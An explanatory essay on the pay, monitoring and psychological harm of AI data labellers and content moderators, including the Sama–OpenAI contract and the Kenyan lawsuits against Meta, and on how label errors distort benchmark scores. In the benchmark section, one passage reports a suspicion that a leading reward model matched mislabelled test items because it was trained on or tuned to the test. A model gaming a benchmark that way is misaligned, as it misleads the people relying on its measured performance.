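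The best-known figures for Kenya and the Philippines are older and come from journalists. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that workers at Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling harmful text. Tan and Cabato (2023), in *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'*, interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who worked on Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for completed tasks. The freelancers often earned less than the local minimum wage, but sometimes more. The interviews show that many workers on one platform had these problems, but 36 people cannot show how common the problems were across the country.

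### Doctors, lawyers and scientists

At the high end of the pay scale, AI companies pay experts for answers and judgements that an untrained person cannot give. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists to train and test models, announced in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average and that it was paying over $1.5 million a day to a network of more than 30,000 people. That is about $50 a day per person, or some 35 minutes of paid work. Many members presumably did no work on any given day while others worked long hours, so an expert's yearly income cannot be calculated from the hourly rate alone.

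A doctorate doesn't guarantee the high rate either. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had looked for experts in specific areas of biology, then put them on the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. The worker thought companies were taking advantage of people whose qualifications were hard to use elsewhere.

The labelling vendor Scale AI describes its contributors as highly skilled. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) describes research that Scale commissioned from a consultancy, which calls annotators a "key enabler of AI growth". Scale has an obvious interest in presenting the work as respectable, but its argument also supports the workers' case for better pay, because $14 an hour looks harder to justify if annotation is skilled and AI companies depend on it.

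### Who sets the rate

On an open platform, the requester sets a price and sees whether anyone accepts it. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), requesters arguably have the most influence there, because workers depend on them for pay and the platform depends on them for profit. The paper studies how requesters see workers for this reason and because, in its view, platforms have resisted change.

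Competition between outsourcing firms can hold the rate down. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employs some of its Google raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suggest that GlobalLogic may use this arrangement to make the staffing firms bid against each other. Large clients can also spread their work across many vendors, which makes it easier to move work away from an expensive one. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, looked at 30 data-work vendors and linked Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

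Workers also compete with each other, often with people in places where living costs are much lower. A platform can offer the same image to label to someone in Michigan, Caracas or Dhaka, and whoever accepts first gets it. If enough people will accept two cents, the requester doesn't need to offer five. A surplus of workers lengthens the wait between tasks too, so it can lower hourly earnings even when the piece rate stays the same.

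Pay differs so much between countries partly because some tasks are open only to workers in certain places. Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish speakers from Spain can pay over three times as much as recordings from Latin America. She also cites a study of the site Freelancer in which Latin American workers were 42% less likely than workers in Spain to win jobs from employers in Spain. Some of Rahman and Sultana's participants posed as freelancers in the United States, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location. Their willingness to take this risk suggests that clients treat workers differently depending on where they live.

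Mushro adds that some annotation firms base task payments on typical hourly earnings, so they start from what workers will accept, and the value of the finished label sets only an upper limit. Her account also fits the US evidence, where Telus paid Gill 25 cents more than Missouri's minimum wage and he expected to lose his job when the minimum rose to $15.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that US data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries, and that the industry is driving a race to the bottom everywhere. This is convincing for waiting, unpaid tests and unexplained suspensions, but it does not hold for hourly pay. Their own median of $15 an hour is at least six times Alejandra's target, even on the most favourable assumption about her hours. Local minimum wages and the need for people who know American English and American life probably protect US raters from some of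 the worldwide competition.

Organising can also raise the rate. In 2023, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, pay for raters who evaluated Google's search results rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. Vendors were still employing raters two years later. Although this is a single case, it suggests that an hour of rating was already worth at least $14 to the buyer, so raters on $10 had probably been earning less than their work was worth.

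### Buyer power

Economists also study the gap between pay and value by looking at how much requesters compete for workers. If competition were strong, a requester who paid less than the others would get no workers. Mechanical Turk seemed to offer such competition, since it had thousands of requesters on one site and workers could switch between them with a click. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri, 2020) tested whether it did, or whether requesters had monopsony power, which is a buyer's power to hold a price down.

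They estimated the elasticity of labour supply to a single requester, *e*, which is the percentage increase in the work a requester gets after raising pay by 1%. In the first of two methods, they took a large collection of Mechanical Turk task listings and treated the time a batch took to fill as a sign of how many workers wanted it. Simply comparing high-paid and low-paid tasks would be misleading, because the high-paid ones may be harder. So they used machine learning to predict each task's pay and filling time from its features, then checked whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted.

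For the second method, which did not need those predictions, Dube and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had varied workers' pay at random and observed how much work they did. Because pay was random, differences in task difficulty could not explain differences in the amount of work done. Both methods gave elasticities of around 0.1, so a requester who raised pay by 10% would get only about 1% more work, and one who cut it by 10% would lose only about 1%.

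To see why this gives the requester power, suppose a unit of work is worth *v* to the requester, who pays *w* for it and gets *L(w)* units. The requester's profit is

profit = (v − w) × L(w)

Raising *w* brings in more work but also costs more on every unit the requester would have got anyway. At the most profitable wage these two effects cancel out, which happens when

(v − w) ÷ w = 1 ÷ e, or w ÷ v = e ÷ (1 + e)

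The share of the value that goes to the worker then depends only on *e*:

| Elasticity of supply (*e*) | Wage as a share of the value of the work |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |

At an elasticity of 0.1, a requester who used this power fully would pay about 9 cents for work worth a dollar.

Dube and colleagues measured how Mechanical Turk workers responded to pay. The 9% figure is calculated from that response, using a formula that assumes requesters maximise profit. If the estimated elasticity is right, 9% is a lower bound on workers' share of the value they produced, and their actual share could have been anywhere from 9% to the whole. Requesters may have paid more than 9% because they thought it fair, wanted careful answers, worried about their reputation on workers' forums or had never tried a lower price. Academic requesters may not have been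 maximising profit at all.

Hara and colleagues found a median wage of about $2 an hour in their log. If that had been 9% of the value of the work, an hour would have been worth about $22 to requesters. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. The share is also very sensitive to *e*. Workers may take time to notice which requesters pay well, so a lasting raise could attract more of them than a brief experiment suggests. An elasticity of 0.5 would already raise the lower bound to 33%.

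These estimates describe only Mechanical Turk. A few large platforms may have similar power over annotators in Latin America, as Mushro argues, but she does not measure it. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's contract with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour for the labelling work in Kenya, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama had to cover managers, offices and quality checks out of the difference, so it was not all profit. The labels may have been worth more than $12.50 an hour to OpenAI, since it would have bought them only if it expected them to be worth at least that much.

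The effect of a minimum rate depends on whether low pay comes from buyer power or simply from a surplus of workers. In a competitive market, requesters who already pay all that the work is worth to them would respond to a higher minimum by posting fewer tasks. With strong buyer power, requesters pay less than the work is worth to them, so a moderate minimum could raise pay without reducing the available work, and might even attract more workers. Given the elasticities, I think the second case is more likely for the old Mechanical Turk. If a client can move work between countries and only one of them sets a minimum, workers there could still lose their tasks.

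### Why people choose the work

Many data workers want to keep the job and improve it. Scale AI says contributors can choose when and how they take part, according to Eastern Eye. The union's own survey also found that respondents valued remote work and flexible hours, and 34% reported a disability. One GlobalLogic contractor had moved to online work after catching Covid three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania fitted her hours around her daughter's naps because she could not afford childcare. People like these may not be able to take a slightly better-paid job in a local shop.

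Platform work can also be better than other local jobs. Abdi, a Kenyan freelancer interviewed by Fairwork, started on Remotasks as a student and used online work to pay for his education. He described the experience as rewarding, despite high commissions and sudden account suspensions on Fiverr, the freelance site he used next. Rahman and Sultana's participants saw platform work as a step up from the jobs open to people with little money or schooling. Clients might have no reason to hire in Dhaka if they had to pay US wages there.

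This is a serious objection to anyone who would rather see the work disappear than stay badly paid, but it is a weaker defence of the current rates. People who take a job show that they prefer it to their other options, which can be true even if it pays less than the legal minimum or a small fraction of the work's value. People with few alternatives are also less likely to leave over pay, which gives the buyer power over them. A parent who can only work while their child naps may accept a lower wage for the flexibility, but the vendor may be able to pay less than that flexibility alone would justify.

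The flexibility also has limits. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, described leaving computers on overnight and starting work at 3 a.m. when good tasks appeared. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only three of the 42 disabled respondents who answered a question about workplace adjustments had received any. Claims that the work pays better than local alternatives need better evidence. Abdi and the Bangladeshi workers describe opportunity and status, but neither account compares their hourly earnings, including unpaid time, with what they would have made in another job.

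### Monitoring, and disputes over Scale AI

Workers paid by the hour often have to prove that they are working. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators against Scale AI over how the Outlier platform checks its workers. Two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. noyb alleges that Outlier breaches the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by tracking workers invasively and making them go through biometric identity checks to earn money.

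According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. The complaints also allege that some workers asked for their personal data and received no answer. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, obtains consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the allegations when the articles appeared.

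Scale's own terms link monitoring to pay, regardless of who is right. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a notice dated August 2026 for projects that use screen monitoring. On these projects, Scale can capture an image of the worker's screen about once a minute. If software detects a violation, Scale may suspend the account or withhold payment, in severe cases after a single image. Workers who refuse the monitoring cannot start a paid session on that project. Although Scale's public reply emphasises consent, the notice states that Scale relies on its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR for this monitoring, not on consent.

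Other disputes are about wages. Briefly's *Scale AI faces a new investigation into how it treats its workforce* reports that San Francisco's labour standards office was looking into the company's treatment of city residents, though the office had not specified which practices. Scale said it was cooperating and complied fully with local law. The National reports that Surge AI, a competitor, faces a class action alleging that it deliberately misclassified annotators as contractors and required them to train outside paid hours. If a court agreed, the workers could be owed a minimum wage for that training. The claims have not been proven in court, so they do not establish how much workers were underpaid.

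### New rules in Europe and at the ILO

The EU's Platform Work Directive, passed in 2024, deals with employment status. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxis, and it applies to people working in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, national law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A data worker who gains that status gets whatever minimum wage, sick pay and paid leave the country gives its employees.

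Workers who remain self-employed gain less, but platforms must still explain how their automated systems affect people's work and give written reasons when they suspend an account or refuse payment. A worker in Spain in Alejandra's position could therefore demand the explanation that she never received in Peru. But the directive sets no rate of pay and does not require platforms to pay the self-employed for waiting. If a government is late in passing its law to implement the directive, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

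An international treaty could reach further. Early in 2025 the ILO published proposals for a convention that would cover online platform work and would normally apply the law of the country where the worker is. Fairwork notes that this would help online workers, whose platform is often in another jurisdiction. But the proposals also let governments exclude "limited categories" of workers and platforms, and Fairwork fears this could leave online workers out. In June 2025 delegates to the ILO's annual conference chose to work towards a binding convention with a supporting recommendation, and scheduled the second and final round of negotiations for June 2026.

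An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so the negotiations alone do not change anyone's pay. For an annotator in Lima to benefit, Peru would have to ratify the convention, decide that it covers online piecework, and find a way to enforce a ruling against a platform that may have no office in the country.

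## Content moderation and the labels it produces

Each decision that a content moderator makes can later serve as a label. When a user reports a video as violent, it joins a queue, and the platform's software passes it to a moderator. She compares it with the platform's written policy, which might ban footage of a killing but allow it in a news report. She leaves the video up, removes it or refers it to a senior colleague, and records any rule it broke. She has a target for how many items to finish in a shift. Later an auditor checks a sample of her decisions and marks each one right or wrong.

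In Kenya, former moderators are suing Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama, partly over how closely Meta was involved in this process. Lawyers for former moderator Daniel Motaung say Meta's software measured screen time and movement during working hours, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Meta has filed an affidavit denying that its moderation system had surveillance features. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the moderators call that misleading.

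### What an accuracy score measures

A moderator's accuracy score is a measure of agreement:

accuracy score = audited decisions the auditor agrees with ÷ all audited decisions

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose a moderator and an auditor each apply the policy correctly to 95% of videos, their mistakes are unrelated, and the only choices are "keep" and "remove". They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%), so the moderator's score, the share of videos on which they agree, is 90.5%. She could raise it by learning the auditor's habits, including the bad ones, without applying the policy any better.

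When an auditor checks only a small sample of decisions, a moderator's score depends partly on luck. If a moderator agrees with the auditor 95% of the time in the long run, and the auditor checks 50 decisions a week, the moderator has a 46% chance of scoring below a 95% target in any given week. For a moderator who agrees 98% of the time, the chance is still about 8%.

A policy change can lower a moderator's score even if her decisions stay the same. Suppose she scores 96% on 100 posts, eight of which contain an insult that the policy allows and that she correctly leaves up. If the platform then banned the insult, the same 100 decisions would score 88%. A new auditor who reads an old rule more strictly could have the same effect without any announced change.

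### From decisions to filters

Social media companies had already used labelled examples to train software to detect hate speech and other abuse, and OpenAI copied the method in 2021. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned from hundreds of billions of words, many from the internet, and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo (2023) explains in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training text by hand. OpenAI instead sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama for labelling and used the labelled passages to train a detector.

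OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before they reached the user. It also said that the labelling helped it remove toxic text from the training data of tools like ChatGPT. A wrong label may lead the detector to block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through. It can also change what a chatbot learns by affecting which text is removed from the training data.

Some passages had no obviously correct label. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence if it began with a rape but later described the victim as responding willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Whichever label she chose, it would not have recorded her doubt for the detector to learn from.

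Moderators' decisions have another weakness as training data because they record what a policy required on a particular day. If a platform bans an insult in June and trains a filter on the whole year's decisions, the filter gets contradictory examples of the same insult. Somebody has to relabel the older posts or leave them out. The decisions also cover only posts that a user or an algorithm flagged, so a filter may learn little about abuse that neither flags.

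### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama employed staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" firm. In late 2021 it signed three contracts with OpenAI worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers in Kenya, split into three teams, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

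OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the labellers were "agents", on a basic salary of about $170 a month plus a bonus of around $70 for the explicit material. They could also earn commission for accuracy and speed, but this made little difference. An agent took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and $1.44 after beating every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, could take home up to $2. Sama disputed several points:

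| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Group and individual sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

Sama declined to say which jobs paid near $3.74, and replied that the $12.50 covered all the costs of the project, not only wages.

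The workload, which is disputed, affects the labels as well as the workers. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people take about four minutes to read 1,000 words. A worker has just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, compared with nearly eight at 70. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets.

The contract figures allow a rough check. OpenAI put the value of the work at about $150,000 after the early cancellation, which would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. In that time, workers could label about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the workers' figure. "Tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure better. But the workers' figure could also fit if two or three people labelled each passage, as is common in data work.

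In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that the staff involved had not vetted the request properly. OpenAI said it never wanted such images and had not opened them, and blamed a miscommunication.

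Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It told staff that it did not want to expose them to such content again. Four employees said managers told them the reason was a TIME article, published on 14 February, about Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have contributed to the decision.

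Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller said they had told management that the work was "a way to provide for our families". In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all content moderation work. It let a $3.9 million Facebook contract lapse, which eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

### Evidence of psychological harm

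Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama in Nairobi, and says he did not know that moderation could damage his mental health. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. A diagnosis is good evidence about one person, because a clinician can ask about the patient's history and consider other causes, but it cannot show how many of Motaung's colleagues became ill.

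The same limit applies to the larger Kenyan suit. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* describes filings in which 185 moderators link PTSD and other disorders to footage of terrorism, murder and child sexual abuse. Moderators who are ill have more reason to join such a suit, so the rate of PTSD among the claimants could be much higher than among moderators in general, even if every diagnosis is correct.

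One of the OpenAI labellers had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and called the work "torture". All four people Perrigo interviewed described being mentally scarred. If their accounts are accurate, at least a ninth of the roughly 36 labellers were affected, and possibly all of them. In 2023, moderators in Nairobi told Coda Story about PTSD, depression, insomnia and thoughts of suicide. Coda Story estimates that moderation contractors employ about 100,000 people worldwide, so a few dozen interviews are weak evidence about the average moderator.

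A screening survey is a better way to measure how common the harm is. Researchers give a standard symptom questionnaire to a large sample and count the people who score above a cut-off. A high score indicates a probable disorder, which a clinician would still have to confirm. To link the disorder to the material, researchers also need a comparison group with similar pay, shifts and contracts, such as call-centre staff, because night work and the fear of losing a job can cause distress too. The Kenyan court filings and interviews have no such group. They make it very plausible that the work has seriously harmed some people, but they do not show how common that harm is.

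### Costs that wages leave out

The $70 bonus in effect paid agents for exposure to explicit material. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, it comes to 39 cents an hour. If an agent on $240 a month, including the bonus, is too ill to work for a month after the project ends and gets no sick pay, she loses more than three months' worth of bonuses, before paying for any treatment. The bonus also stopped when Sama moved workers to other projects, although symptoms can last for years.

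Neither the hourly wage nor the unpaid share of working time reflects any of this, since a sleepless night or a trip to a clinic is not working time. If the employer does not pay for treatment and recovery, the worker, their family or the public health service has to.

Employers say they provide support, such as Sama's therapists. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. Facebook says it requires contractors to offer "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". These statements describe what workers are entitled to, but the four labellers said that pressure to be productive kept them from using the counselling. A count of sessions attended in paid time would therefore be more informative than a list of benefits.

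### The Kenyan lawsuits

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour and human trafficking, and that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. He wants compensation for current and former staff, and an order giving outsourced moderators the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees.

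The group case followed in 2023, when Sama stopped moderating content and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. The moderators say that Sama laid them off for organising a union. They also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Reports of the sum at stake differ about eightfold. Associated Press gives $1.6 billion, while the account of the court filings gives 25.9 billion Kenyan shillings, or roughly $200 million. The second figure seems more likely because it works out to 140 million shillings a person, close to the 120 million a person that 30 other former moderators are seeking, based on the total in Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

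Meta argues that it never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts have no power over a foreign company. The labour court rejected the jurisdiction argument in both cases in 2023, and Meta lost its appeal in September 2024. The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed* reports that in 2025 the labour court refused to pause the group case while Meta turned to the Supreme Court.

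In June 2023, a Kenyan court ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supports the moderators. The ruling came well before any full hearing, so it did not settle the case.

Interim orders helped the moderators less than they had hoped. The court told Meta to keep paying their wages, and a speaker on Tech Policy Press accused Meta and Sama of violating such orders. But in December 2023 a judge found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). DW reports that settlement talks had collapsed that October after the moderators rejected an offer they considered too low.

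Four years after Motaung sued, the cases had still not had a full hearing. The court postponed its rulings in February 2026, which frustrated the moderators quoted in allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination. It also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim.

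Sama may no longer exist when the court rules. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company told creditors in November that it was winding down and selling its assets. An award against Sama alone might then be worth little, so the moderators' chances of compensation may depend on whether the court holds Meta responsible. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, also called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing firms.

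Kenya's parliament could change the rules in the meantime. *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025) describes a High Court petition against a business bill that had passed the Senate. The petitioning workers say technology companies lobbied for the bill in response to the moderators' lawsuits.

### Layoffs, and the human work that remains

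Moderators elsewhere are in dispute with Meta's contractors too. Lawyers were preparing claims for moderators in Accra, Ghana, in April 2025, and staff at Covalen in Dublin went on strike in January 2026. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025. The main unions had agreed to the redundancy package, but a small union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the layoffs. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, and that FIST calls the layoffs retaliation.

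Telus attributed these cuts to the end of its Meta contract, so they are not clear evidence that AI is replacing moderators. Sama gave the same reason when it announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi in April 2026, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama had left content moderation three years earlier, so most of those jobs were probably in other data work. A client might drop a contractor because software can now do the work, because another firm is cheaper, or because the workers have become a legal risk, and the layoffs alone do not show which reason applies. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* favours the legal-risk explanation and accuses Meta of avoiding responsibility for documented harms.

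Where software takes over moderation, it is likely to start with posts that closely resemble ones people have already labelled. Moderators still have to judge ambiguous posts, handle appeals, and label posts afresh whenever the policy changes. Other workers check the software's decisions, as those at Alamo in Buenos Aires did several years ago.

The change would also affect moderators' scores. Suppose a moderator agrees with the auditor on 99% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones. If four in five posts are easy, she scores 95.2%. If software then handles enough of the easy posts that they make up only half of her queue, she scores 89.5%, although she is as good at the job as before. An employer who kept the old target would penalise her for getting harder work.

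## How workers' labels become measured accuracy

Developers measure a model's accuracy on a test by comparing its answers with reference labels, the answers that the test's makers treat as correct. Workers usually supply these labels. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label. Like a moderator's score, it measures agreement, so a correct answer can be counted as a mistake if the label is wrong.

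### Errors in the answer key

On a yes/no task, let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of reference labels that are wrong. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the workers' errors, the calculation is the same as for the moderator and her auditor:

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a model answers a fraction a of two-choice questions correctly, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. The first term covers items where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong. With 5% of labels wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5% and one that is right 92% of the time scores 87.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 2.7. A perfect model would score 95%. When a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer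 from the model rarely matches a wrong label, and measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e).

Labelling errors unrelated to the models' own mistakes make models look worse and more alike, but leave the better one ahead. Errors that a model shares with the workers can reverse the order. Suppose a test has 2,000 photographs to label "dog" or "other", and workers mislabelled 100 of them, mostly by taking wolves for dogs. Model A's mistakes are unrelated to the workers' mistakes. Model B learned from labels by the same workers and also takes wolves for dogs.

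| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Matches on 1,900 correctly labelled photographs | 1,805 | 1,820 |
| Matches on 100 wrongly labelled photographs | 5 | 80 |
| Measured accuracy | 90.5% | 95.0% |

With the same true accuracy, Model B would overtake Model A by repeating only 36 of the 100 mistakes.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compared reward models on items that its statistical method had flagged as mislabelled. One leading reward model matched the flagged labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. The paper suggests that the model's training data may have included the test, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test.

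Another case is RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which models sort into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of its labels are faulty, yet the best published score is 98.8%. Some of the faulty labels are ambiguous, but 3.84% of pages are labelled with the wrong category and belong in another. If the test pages have about the same error rate as the whole set, a model that classified all of these mislabelled pages correctly could score at most 96.2%, and a model that scored 98.8% must have repeated at least two thirds of the wrong labels.

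The errors are easy for a model to learn because they follow patterns. Some 84% of the "letters" that Larson and Leach relabelled were really memos. Many pages are only a notice that the image is unavailable online, and most of these carry the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test as an advertisement, including the 11 with some other label. Library staff, not crowd workers, probably assigned the original categories, but a model can learn patterns of error from any labeller.

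### Combining several answers

Test makers often ask several workers to label the same item and take the majority answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

The majority label from five workers is right 94.2% of the time, 4.6 percentage points more often than the majority label from three. At 5 cents a label, labelling 1,000 photographs costs $150 with three workers and $250 with five, so the extra accuracy costs $100.

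Shared mistakes make the extra workers much less useful. Suppose every worker mislabels the same tenth of the photographs in the same way and is right on 88.9% of the others, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%. Adding more workers cannot raise accuracy above 90%, because they all give the same wrong answer on the remaining tenth. So if workers had the same misleading instructions, their unanimous agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

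A simple majority also gives a careless worker the same vote as a careful one. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each worker's reliability in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It needs no answer key:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as provisionally true.
2. For each worker, calculate how often they gave each answer when each provisional answer was true. One worker might say "dog" for 95% of dogs but also for 30% of other animals, and the method keeps these two rates separate.
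3. Use the rates, and how common each answer is, to recalculate the probability of every possible answer for each item.
4. Replace the majority answers with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla 60% each, on a task where half the photographs show dogs. Ana labels a photograph "dog", while Ben and Carla label it "other". If the photograph shows a dog, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that it shows a dog is therefore 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although Ana is outvoted.

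The standard method still assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If most of them label wolves as dogs, the method starts from the wrong answers and rates the one person who recognises wolves as unreliable. A requester who rejected work that differed from the combined answer would also refuse to pay her. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Humans Hallucinate Too* of a similar risk on questions of opinion, where such weighting can sideline people whose views are unusual but consistent.

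### The ten test sets of 2021

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound for label errors. Today's language models are mostly tested on other datasets, but later audits build on this work.

To find possible label errors, Northcutt and colleagues had a model predict a label for each item without training on that item. An algorithm called confident learning then estimated how often workers had confused each pair of categories, and picked out the items for which the model scored a different label most clearly above the original. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each candidate and chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For the two largest sets, workers checked only a sample. Northcutt and colleagues counted a candidate as an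 error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the original label alone. On average, 51% of the candidates were errors.

This definition includes items on which the workers could not agree. The right-hand column below, calculated from the paper's counts, covers only errors for which a majority of workers chose the model's suggestion.

| Test set | Content | All errors | Errors with an agreed replacement |
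|---|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Drawings | 10.12% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% | 1.6% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 0.7% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% | 0.7% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% | Not given |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% | 0.2% |
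| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 0.1% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which Northcutt and colleagues call a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the algorithm did not flag. But workers agreed on a replacement label for only about half of these errors. In the film reviews, they failed to agree on one for 552 of the 725 items counted as errors.

Experts later re-examined 1,934 ImageNet photographs, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5. They found problems with 16% of the photographs that the algorithm had not flagged, which raised the estimated share of ImageNet photographs with label problems from 6% to nearly 20%. Most of the additional problem photographs fitted two labels. If the expert results hold for the whole set, only about 5% of ImageNet's photographs have a label that should be replaced with another. The workers had also accepted the model's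 suggestion too readily for photographs that the experts thought neither label fitted.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues think larger models may have learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

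This reversal probably exaggerates the effect. Another model, ResNet-50, had helped select the photographs and suggested the replacement labels, so it and similar models had an advantage on those photographs. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second. The same trend appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10. A different type of model had picked the candidate images there, but models of that type could have had the same advantage.

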